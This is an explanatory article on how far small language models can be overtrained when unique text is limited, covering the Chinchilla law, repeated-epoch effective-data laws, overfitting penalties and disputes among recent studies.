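# Data constraints on overtraining: repeated epochs and the limits of token-to-parameter ratios

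## Overtraining, epochs and unique text

Overtraining means training a language model on more text, relative to its size, than would minimize prediction error for the same training compute. Developers do this deliberately because a small model is cheaper to run than a large one, and extra training text can improve the small model. But overtraining requires a lot of text, and good text is limited, so developers often train on the same text several times. How far a model can be overtrained therefore depends partly on how well repeated text can substitute for new text.

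### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. N is the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. An epoch is one full pass over the training text.

Loss is the usual measure of a model's quality, and lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, taken over all tokens in a held-out text and measured in nats per token. A loss of 2.16 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in nine.

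Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes a total compute of C ≈ 6ND. Running the finished model takes only the prediction step, or about 2N FLOPs per token. Training on a repeated token takes as much compute as training on a fresh one.

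### The Chinchilla law

A developer with a fixed C can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with a formula that later researchers call the Chinchilla law, after a model in the same paper:

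L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that depend on the type of model and the text.

The figure of about 20 tokens per parameter came first from direct measurement. One set of runs fixed compute at nine levels and varied the model size within each. At every level, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, since smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones got too little training. One estimate put the best budget at 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 205 billion for a 10-billion-parameter one. The researchers then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which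 had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The formula should lead to the same figure. With 6ND fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens, and loss is lowest where those two changes cancel out:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Since α and β are close, the ratio D/N that solves this equation hardly changes as budgets grow. But the constants in the 2022 paper implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's own measurements. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the discrepancy to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, refitted the law, and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Those values give a ratio of around 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues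 (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio also holds under three ways of counting the models' parameters, even though the counts differ by as much as 15%.

These results all come from one family of models and one mix of text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses 20 tokens per parameter as its baseline for a newer family, but notes that the optimum for that family may differ.

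The law's additive form is a more serious weakness for overtraining, because it implies that an extra token lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a grid of 404 training runs and found that larger models gain more from extra text than small ones. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power before adding E. On their own set of runs, this cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on the 404-run grid the equivalent error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The Chinchilla law works well when N and D are in ordinary proportion, but its errors grow as the ratio moves away from that range, as it does in overtrained models.

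### Why developers go past 20

The Chinchilla optimum minimises loss for a given training bill and leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. If users will send and receive D_inf tokens over the model's life, total compute is

6ND + 2N·D_inf

and for a target loss the developer looks for the N and D that make the total smallest. N multiplies both terms, so heavy use favours a smaller model. In their example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 17% of total compute.

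Using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, has a predicted loss of 2.16. A 4-billion-parameter model reaches the same predicted loss on about 400 billion tokens, or 100 per parameter. Training the smaller model takes 25% more compute, but serving each token takes half as much. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 240 billion served tokens, and popular models can serve billions of tokens a day.

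If the model is halved again, to 2 billion parameters, it would need about 2.7 trillion tokens to match that loss, nearly seven times as many as the 4-billion-parameter model. Below roughly 1.2 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the A/N^α term alone accounts for all the loss the target allows. These figures probably make the smallest models look better than they are, given the errors in the additive form.

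Answering each question many times strengthens the case for small models, because a model half the size gets twice as many attempts on the same inference budget. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that draw k separate answers and succeed if any one is right. Two methods of analysis, applied to 106 models of up to 901 million parameters, both put the best ratio of training tokens to parameters far above 20. Heavily overtrained models, trained afterwards as a check, did better than Chinchilla-style models at the same budgets. The tasks were simple, chosen to suit models of that size.

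Sometimes the target device determines a model's size. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, describes a model for phones and smart glasses. The team tested sizes from about 50 million to 1.3 billion parameters on an iPad Pro, with a limit of 300 MB of peak memory and a target speed of 200 tokens per second. The largest candidate to meet both requirements had about 300 million parameters. When the device fixes the parameter count N, a developer can no longer trade training text for model size, so the Chinchilla ratio is little help.

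### Overtraining and overfitting

Overtraining and overfitting are different problems. Overtraining is an inefficient use of training compute. An overtrained model's loss may still be falling, but a larger model would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. An overfitted model has adapted to its training text in ways that raise its loss on new text.

Overtraining on fresh text carries little risk of overfitting, because each token is new to the model. Training loss therefore estimates loss on unseen text, and Hoffmann and colleagues used it that way. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any data. Loss for the 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger models, tested up to 1,000 at most, had not levelled off either. The gains did shrink,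 and when Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law only to runs at ordinary ratios, it overestimated how much more text would help at extreme ones.

Repeating training text makes overfitting a practical worry. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, but they also trained for as many as 1,500 epochs and saw loss fall and eventually rise again. A model can overfit without being overtrained. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained for 100 epochs on 100 million tokens has a token-to-parameter ratio (D/N) of 10, half the Chinchilla figure, but it also has ten parameters for every distinct token, which leaves plenty of room to memorise the text.

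### Training tokens and unique tokens

That case shows why one ratio is not enough. If the training text has U unique tokens and the model trains on it for R epochs, the total number of training tokens is D = U × R. Training tokens per parameter, D/N, includes the repeats, while unique tokens per parameter, U/N, excludes them and equals D/N divided by R.

Training a 1-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 1 trillion tokens gives D/N = 4,000 and U/N = 1,000. Other combinations arrive at the same D/N:

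| Unique tokens (U) | Epochs (R) | Training tokens (D) | D/N | U/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion | 1 | 4 trillion | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 4 trillion | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 billion | 40 | 4 trillion | 4,000 | 100 |

All three runs used about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, and a developer who publishes only parameters and training tokens would report identical figures for them, but the three models would not be equally good. A finite text supply limits U directly, but it limits D only through the number of repeats that are still worth the compute. Whether it limits overtraining in practice depends on this difference between D/N and U/N. The Chinchilla law can't be used to separate the effects of D and U, because every run behind it used less than one epoch, so the two were equal.

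### Current practice

Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected figures for 257 base models, meaning models before any later training to follow instructions. They included only models whose developers state both the parameter count and the training token count, and checked each against its source. The medians for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, are far above 20:

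| Model size | Median training tokens per parameter (D/N) | Multiple of the Chinchilla ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 billion | about 6,800 | 340 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 52 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 | about 10 |

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the median is 1,640 tokens per active parameter. The survey covers only developers who disclose their token counts.

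The token-to-parameter ratio falls with model size largely because the amount of training text varies much less than parameter count. At these medians, a model with 500 million parameters trains on 3.4 trillion tokens, one with 3 billion on 3.1 trillion, and one with 30 billion on 6.3 trillion. The smallest models therefore have the highest ratios without needing unusually large collections of text.

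These are all values of D/N, and U/N is lower wherever developers repeated text. Huang and colleagues calculate that even if the median model in the middle group had trained for four epochs, it would still have 260 unique tokens per parameter, 13 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Comparing tokens-per-parameter ratios between papers takes care because researchers count parameters differently. In their own experiments, Huang and colleagues exclude embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and back. This reduces the count for their 60-million-parameter model to 27 million and more than doubles its ratio. The choice matters less for large models, where embeddings are a small share of the total.

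Recent small models from individual developers have token-to-parameter ratios well above the survey's median. MNN-Pocket-0.3B was trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly 13,700 per parameter. Liquid AI's March 2026 announcement, *LFM2.5-350M*, describes a 350-million-parameter model for which the company increased the training text from 10 trillion tokens to 28 trillion. That is 80,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla ratio, or 7 billion tokens in total.

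The published scores don't show how much the additional 18 trillion tokens helped, because Liquid AI also added large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. The new version's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose only from 19.3 to 20.0, while its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 18.2 to 40.7. The Alibaba team, which trained a model of nearly the same size on about a seventh of the text, argues in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* that for models this small, better data and training schedules matter much more than additional tokens.

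## The four-epoch finding and its scaling law

In results first published in 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found from more than 400 training runs that training for about four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. Until then, most developers of large language models had trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. One exception was Galactica, a family of science models trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens. Its developers had no matching run on fresh text, so nobody could tell how much the repetition had hurt performance.

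### The main test

Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. Most of the text came from C4, a large collection of cleaned English web pages. In the main test, they trained three model sizes, each on a fixed number of tokens, and varied how much of the text was unique, filling the rest with repeats. Runs of the same size had the same N, D and compute, and each smaller text collection was a subset of the larger ones. Any difference in loss therefore came from repetition.

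| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | D/N | Unique tokens at four epochs (U) | U/N at four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 55 billion | 20 | 14 billion | 5 |
| 4.2 billion | 84 billion | 20 | 21 billion | 5 |
| 8.7 billion | 178 billion | 20 | 44 billion | 5 |

The researchers tried 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 14 and 44 epochs. Loss on held-out text was always lowest with one epoch, but the first few repeats raised it only slightly. After four epochs on 44 billion tokens, the 8.7-billion-parameter model's loss was only 0.5% higher than after one epoch on 178 billion. They repeated the test on OSCAR, a noisier web collection, and saw the same trend.

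They also gave the finished models 19 language tests, scaling the scores so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result 100. These are the averages for the models trained on C4:

| Epochs | 2.8 billion | 4.2 billion | 8.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

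Up to four epochs, the differences are within the noise. The noise is considerable at 8.7 billion parameters, where the averages, unlike those at the smaller sizes, do not come from five separate runs. The largest model lost 3.3 points between four and seven epochs, but about 2 of those points came from a single test with 56 questions.

The drop at 44 epochs is real and appears at every model size. The models in those runs overfit the training text, and their loss on held-out text began to rise partway through. Their loss on the training text ended lower than in any run with more unique text. The largest model had only 4 billion unique tokens at 44 epochs, about two parameters per token.

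A brief rise in held-out loss is not always a reason to stop training. Galactica's developers stopped when the loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of new epochs in some of their largest runs, but the loss soon began falling again.

### Deriving effective data

To predict the results of other combinations, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla law with effective data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss as the repeated text. They assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed share, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. The first pass is worth U tokens, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After R epochs the total is

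D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)·U

Everything after the first U is a geometric series, and summing it gives

D′ = U + U · [(1 − δ)/δ] · [1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1)]

The fraction (1 − δ)/δ is the value of all possible repeats added together, measured in multiples of U. Call it R*. If δ is small, then δ is close to 1/R* and 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*). Substituting both gives the published form:

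D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

With one epoch, the second term is zero, so D′ equals U. With a few epochs, the exponential is nearly a straight line, so D′ is close to the full U × R. With very many epochs, the exponential approaches zero and D′ levels off at U(1 + R*).

The best fit to 182 of the runs was R* ≈ 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. (The main text of the paper gives the share lost as 1 − 1/R*, but by the derivation in its appendix it is about 1/R*.) The formula then gives:

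| Epochs (R) | Effective data (D′) | Average value of a training token (D′/D) | Value of the latest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97U | 98% | 94% |
| 4 | 3.7U | 93% | 82% |
| 8 | 6.6U | 83% | 63% |
| 16 | 10.6U | 66% | 38% |
| 40 | 15.2U | 38% | 8% |
| No limit | 16.4U | – | – |

A developer with 1 trillion unique tokens could therefore get the equivalent of about 3.7 trillion unique tokens from four epochs and 10.6 trillion from sixteen. No amount of repetition would raise this above 16.4 trillion. The 40-epoch run in the table wastes more than 60% of its compute.

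### The term for excess parameters

The Chinchilla law's additive form means that going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters helps as much with a single training token as with a trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues considered this absurd for very small amounts of text, so in their law extra parameters lose value in the same way as extra epochs.

They first work out how many parameters would be best for one epoch on the unique text. Their constants put this at 0.051 × U, or one parameter for about every 20 unique tokens. Parameters up to that number count in full. Any beyond it lose value exponentially, with a constant of 5.3 in place of 15.4. The result is an effective parameter count, N′, which can never exceed 6.3 times the starting number. The complete law is

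L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1,488/D′^0.353

In the main test, which trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs, the formula predicts a loss about 0.7% higher than with fresh text, while the researchers measured 0.5%. More than two-thirds of the predicted increase comes from the second correction, N′, because with 44 billion unique tokens the formula counts only 2.2 billion parameters at full value.

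By contrast, once U/N passes about 20, an overtrained model has fewer parameters than the starting number, so N′ equals N and the correction has no effect. A 1-billion-parameter model with 1 trillion unique tokens would need more than 50 billion parameters before any of them counted as excess. For that model, all of the predicted harm from repetition depends on R*.

### How firm is the constant?

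The estimate of 15.4 for R* is very uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions of their formula to the same 182 runs and got very different values. The exact geometric series, without the exponential shortcut, fitted slightly better than the published form, with an R² (the share of the variation in loss that a formula explains) of 0.81 instead of 0.78. But in that version each repeat is worth only 1% less than the one before, which corresponds to an R* of about 95. When they dropped the correction for excess parameters, R* fell to 2.9 and R² to 0.74. Runs with heavy repetition often also had too many parameters for the amount of text, so the fit could attribute the higher loss to either.

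Other groups have also refitted the law. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 ordinary language models on C4 with the same training settings, but on at most 100 million unique tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the law to their own models of up to 1 billion parameters and to the public results of Muennighoff and colleagues.

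| Fit | R* | D′ at 4 epochs | D′ at 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, published form | 15.4 | 3.7U | 10.6U | 16.4U |
| Same runs, exact series | 95 | 3.9U | 14.8U | 96U |
| Same runs, no correction for excess parameters | 2.9 | 2.9U | 3.9U | 3.9U |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 31.2 | 3.9U | 12.9U | 32U |
| Lovelace and colleagues, own runs | 7.8 | 3.5U | 7.6U | 8.8U |
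| Lovelace and colleagues, public runs | 38.7 | 3.9U | 13.4U | 40U |

In five of the six fits, four epochs are worth between 3.5U and 3.9U, so this value hardly depends on the constant. The ceiling varies by a factor of more than 20. A developer can plan around four epochs with some confidence, but the 16.4U ceiling is too uncertain to use as a limit on what repeated text can provide.

Some of the variation may come from how each group trained its models. Muennighoff and colleagues kept most training settings fixed and warn that the returns from extra epochs may depend heavily on choices such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters.

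### Rising loss

Too many epochs can make a model worse, although under this law extra epochs never do harm, because D′ always grows with R, even if only slightly. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the best result from a 146-million-parameter model at 59 epochs, and further training made it worse. Prabhudesai and colleagues, using the same amount of text, found the lowest loss for ordinary models at 50 epochs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss rose after too many repeats, both for general training text and for the specialised text that developers use to adapt a finished model.

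Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and removed most of the runs with rising loss before fitting the law. The chart that compares the law with the main test leaves out the 44-epoch runs, whose final loss the law greatly underestimates. It also shifts each predicted curve to start from the measured one-epoch loss. The close match is therefore good evidence for the law's predictions of how loss changes between 1 and 14 epochs, but not for its predictions of the loss itself.

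They defend the law on the grounds that a developer can stop training when the held-out loss stops falling, and that better settings would probably turn the rise into a plateau. They also tried a version of the law that allows loss to rise, but it made the value of repeated text fade far too slowly. Stopping early avoids the damage, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose the model size and the number of epochs before training begins, and who would expect gains from the law that don't occur.

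### Smaller models or fewer epochs?

When unique text is fixed, the law also implies that most additional compute should go to epochs rather than parameters. Doubling either takes the same amount of compute, but with the published constants, excess parameters lose their value about three times as fast as repeated tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that the largest Galactica model, which had 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 epochs, should have had about 40 billion parameters and been trained for 12.75 epochs.

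They tested this advice by training a pair of models on 25 billion unique tokens with the same compute:

| Parameters | Epochs | Final loss | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 billion | 9.7 | 2.359 | 25.9 |
| 8.7 billion | 7.1 | 2.376 | 23.5 |

The one-epoch law selects the 8.7-billion-parameter model for this budget. The smaller model had 0.7% lower loss. Its lead in test scores is less convincing, because removing the same 56-question test shrinks the gap from 2.4 points to about 0.9.

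Lovelace and colleagues dispute the general advice. Muennighoff and colleagues took the one-epoch part of their law from 54 results that Hoffmann and colleagues had obtained on C4 with different software and a different tokenizer, rather than fitting it to their own runs. This baseline fits poorly even on the 29 one-epoch runs, where no text repeats, with an R² of 0.711. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted it to those runs, R² rose to 0.989.

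They then fitted the two corrections again. The constant for excess parameters rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which is so large that excess parameters lose practically no value. In the published law, that correction seems to have mainly compensated for errors in the baseline. Repeated tokens still lose value in the new fit, so the advice reverses. When text is scarce, a developer should choose a larger model than the one-epoch optimum and train it for fewer epochs.

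The trained pair seems to contradict this because the two laws start from different one-epoch optima. For the pair's compute budget, the published baseline puts the optimum at 8.7 billion parameters, and the correction for repetition lowers it to 6.3 billion. A closely related refit, for which Lovelace and colleagues give full constants, puts the one-epoch optimum at about 5.5 billion. Adding that refit's decay for repeated tokens (R* = 23.8) raises the optimum to about 7 billion, close to the published law's 6.3 billion. The refit even predicts a slightly lower loss for the 6.3-billion-parameter model than for the larger one, 2.347 against 2.349.

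So the refit removes the support for a general rule that epochs should grow faster than parameters. It also leaves the recommendation for Galactica without a basis, since nobody trained the proposed model. The four-epoch result still holds because it compares runs directly and doesn't depend on a formula. The finding that repeated tokens decline in value holds too. On the multi-epoch runs, the refitted baseline has an R² of 0.795, and adding the two corrections raises it to 0.902, even though the parameter correction has almost no effect.

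The refit also does not show that excess parameters are harmless. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens for one epoch, those with more than 2 billion parameters had clearly higher loss than those with 200 million to 1 billion. Lovelace and colleagues model such cases with a different law that adds a penalty for overfitting. This part of the dispute matters little for overtrained models, which have no excess parameters under either version.

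### No overtrained models in the main test

All the runs used to calculate the 0.5% figure had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so none of the models was overtrained. The models trained for four epochs had only about 5 unique tokens per parameter, compared with 1,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model with 1 trillion unique tokens.

The full collection of runs covers a much wider range. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, count 95 different values of D/N in it, from 0.09 to 42,600. But no run used more than 900 billion tokens, so the model with the highest ratio had at most about 21 million parameters.

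The law applies the same R* at every ratio. For the 1-billion-parameter model above, it predicts that four epochs would raise the loss by only 0.06% compared with 4 trillion fresh tokens. This prediction is an extrapolation, and newer measurements suggest that R* is not constant. At 5 and 10 training tokens per parameter, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) estimates that the average repeated token is worth about 60% as much as a fresh one after four epochs and at most 10% as much after eight. With R* at 15.4, the law gives 91% and 80%. The same study finds that models tolerate more epochs as D/N rises, which would mean that the main test underestimates how many epochs overtrained models can tolerate.

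## How many repeats an overtrained small model tolerates

Later experiments show that the number of epochs a model tolerates depends mainly on U/N, the number of unique tokens per parameter, whereas a fixed R* would imply the same number for every model. A model with plenty of unique text for its size can repeat it with almost no harm, while one with little soon overfits. The experiments below repeat the whole training text, but developers often repeat only selected sources.

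### A penalty for overfitting

The effective-data law gives repeated tokens a lower value. Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with repeats included in D. In the penalty, R − 1 is the number of extra epochs and N/U is parameters per unique token. Doubling the extra epochs doubles the penalty, and doubling the unique text halves it. Unlike the effective-data law, this law allows loss to rise with too many epochs.

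A Chinchilla law fitted to the one-epoch runs predicted the loss of the multi-epoch runs as if every token were fresh. The penalty for repetition is the gap between the predicted and actual loss. With P at about 0.023 nats, the formula explains 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data law.

At 5 unique tokens per parameter, the loss penalty for four epochs is 0.023 × 3/5, or about 0.014 nats. That is about 0.6% of a loss of 2.2, close to the 0.5% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured at the same ratio. At 1,000 unique tokens per parameter, the penalty for four epochs is only 0.00007 nats.

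P depends on the training setup. A second set of runs on more heavily filtered web text gave almost the same value, 0.022, but a refit to the 2023 runs gave only 0.0029. The formula is also a simplification, because the measured loss penalty grows more than proportionally with the number of extra epochs. A version with four fitted constants allows for this and explains 99% of the variation. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 1 trillion unique tokens, it predicts a penalty of 0.00015 nats for four epochs, twice the simple formula's figure but still negligible.

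### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. Lovelace and colleagues tested four strengths:

| Weight decay | P (nats) | Loss floor E (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts P by about 70%, but it also raises the loss after one epoch. For a model of about 250 million parameters trained once on 6 billion tokens, the fitted laws predict an increase of about 0.15 nats. If that model trained for four epochs on the same text, the higher weight decay would reduce the repetition penalty by only about 0.002 nats.

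Strong weight decay did help when text was very scarce. With 250 million unique tokens, the two settings performed about equally at 350 million parameters and six epochs, and the stronger one was clearly better at larger budgets. Those models had less than one unique token per parameter, whereas an overtrained model has hundreds or thousands and so has little overfitting to prevent. Lovelace and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, and tuning it for each setting might reduce the harm that strong weight decay does at one epoch.

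### Cost and value

Whether a repeated token is worthwhile depends on what a developer would do instead. Chai and Xiong, in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compare each repeated run with two baselines:

- **One epoch on the same text.** This shows what a developer with no more text gains by continuing to train.
- **One epoch on fresh text, with the same total number of tokens.** This shows what the developer loses by having to repeat, since both runs use the same compute.

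The experiments covered five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and for 1 to 16 epochs. Loss is reported in bits per byte, which does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. In English text, 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 nats per token.

Compared with fresh text, the excess loss closely follows the ratio in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty:

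excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × [(R − 1)·N/U]^1.07 bits per byte

Here N includes embedding parameters. Once the formula includes this ratio, model size has almost no further effect. The agreement is useful because the two groups used different model designs, text and training methods. The constant implies a larger penalty than Lovelace and colleagues found, possibly because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

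To measure the value of repetition, they estimate the effective data, D′, from one-epoch runs on fresh text. The average value of a repeated token, compared with a fresh one, is then

(D′ − U)/(D − U)

A 59-million-parameter model trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens reached 1.0308 bits per byte, compared with 1.0296 for one epoch on 50 billion fresh tokens. The repeated run matched the loss expected from an estimated 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so the second epoch replaced 21.2 billion fresh tokens, or 85% of its length. But loss changes so little with additional data at this ratio that an error of 0.002 bits per byte could put the estimate anywhere from 63% to 112%. At high ratios, researchers can therefore be confident that repeating data raises loss only slightly, even if they are unsure how much fresh data a repeated token replaces.

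A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of fresh text at every ratio in the main set of runs. Value then fell with further epochs, but more slowly when the model had more training tokens per parameter. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

The measured half-value point was 4.0 to 5.3 epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, 6.9 to 8.3 at 100, and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300. The 2023 law with R* fixed at 15.4 gives about 25 epochs for every model. The half-value point is based on the average value of all the repeated epochs, so by then the latest epoch is worth less than half of a fresh one. If the half-value point is ten epochs, training for ten epochs is worth 5.5 epochs of fresh text.

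As the token-to-parameter ratio grows, the harm from repeating data shrinks faster than the benefit fresh text would have brought. Repeated tokens therefore keep more of their value relative to fresh ones, and the half-value point rises. It rises slowly because the harm and the benefit both shrink.

### Why studies disagree about model size

Some studies find that larger models tolerate fewer epochs, while others find little difference. Chai and Xiong attribute most of the disagreement to differences in what each experiment holds fixed.

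On a fixed dataset, a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter. With 1 billion unique tokens, the number of epochs that minimized loss fell from 15.3 for a 127-million-parameter model to 3.6 for a 2-billion-parameter model. Xue and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison in 2023 and reported that larger models degrade more on repeated data.

When the amount of unique text grows in proportion to model size, the difference between small and large models mostly disappears. Chai and Xiong trained seven models, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the best epoch count stayed between 3.7 and 4.4.

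Overtraining reverses the first comparison, because the developer keeps the same text and shrinks the model. Halving the number of parameters doubles U/N, which increases tolerance. In the runs on 1 billion tokens, a 59-million-parameter model had about 17 unique tokens per parameter, and its loss had not clearly risen after 64 epochs. But its loss fell by only 0.094 bits per byte between 1 and 32 epochs, and 0.083 of that came in the first eight. A developer could repeat the text many more times without harming the model, but the model would improve little.

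How much repetition a model tolerates also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens from each. Loss on every source kept falling for at least the first four epochs. By 16 epochs, loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen. The model generally tolerated less repetition of more predictable text.

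The order of the repeats can matter even more. Training on each block of text several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with finishing each full pass before starting the next. An epoch limit that works for full passes may therefore fail for another schedule, even if the model sees each token the same number of times under both.

### Four epochs against fresh text

The most direct test for small models comes from results that Huang and colleagues published in November 2026. While studying a modified model design, they also trained ordinary models on 12.5 to 400 unique tokens per parameter (U/N) for one to four epochs. Many of the amounts of text were four times another, so their results can be used to compare four epochs on the smaller amount with one epoch on the larger, without a fitted formula. The model sizes given here include embeddings, but the U/N ratios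 exclude them.

For the ordinary 134-million-parameter model, the losses in nats were:

| U/N | Four epochs | Fresh text of equal length | Difference | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 2.5483 | 2.5281 | 0.0202 | 76% |
| 25 | 2.4826 | 2.4685 | 0.0141 | 80% |
| 50 | 2.4292 | 2.4234 | 0.0058 | 89% |
| 100 | 2.3904 | 2.3890 | 0.0014 | 96% |

The last column gives value as Chai and Xiong define it, interpolated between the one-epoch losses. As unique text per parameter rises, the penalty for repeating falls and the value of each repeat grows.

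The difference at 100 unique tokens per parameter is close to the noise. When Huang and colleagues repeated some runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was between 0.0003 and 0.0014 nats. The one-epoch baseline could also make fresh text look slightly worse than it is, because its results came from branches of four-epoch runs and kept the settings chosen for the longer run. In seven checks, the branches differed from separately tuned runs by at most 0.0012 nats. Neither problem could explain the 0.0202-nat difference at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter.

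Other model sizes show the same trend, but the loss penalty for repeating data differs. At 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, the penalty for four epochs was 0.029 nats at 60 million parameters, 0.015 at 271 million and 0.007 at 778 million. Embeddings make up a larger share of the smallest models, which explains only part of this decrease. At 100 unique tokens per parameter, the 60-million-parameter model still had a penalty of 0.0046 nats, more than three times that of the 134-million-parameter model. The near-zero penalty in the table may therefore be too low for the smallest models.

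### The dispute over high ratios

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that repeated tokens lose value as unique tokens per parameter rise. Their law lets R*, the total value of all possible repeats in multiples of U, change with both text and model size:

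R* = K·(U/N)^−0.42·N^−0.41

Extrapolating from this law, they recommend four epochs only for models of about 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter (U/N), and fewer epochs for larger models or higher ratios. Huang and colleagues fitted a law in which R* instead rises with U/N, with an exponent of 0.45.

For a 1-billion-parameter model with 1 trillion unique tokens, the two laws give very different results:

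| Law | R* | Value of four epochs, in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 0.6 | 1.6 trillion |
| Huang and colleagues | 41 | 3.9 trillion |

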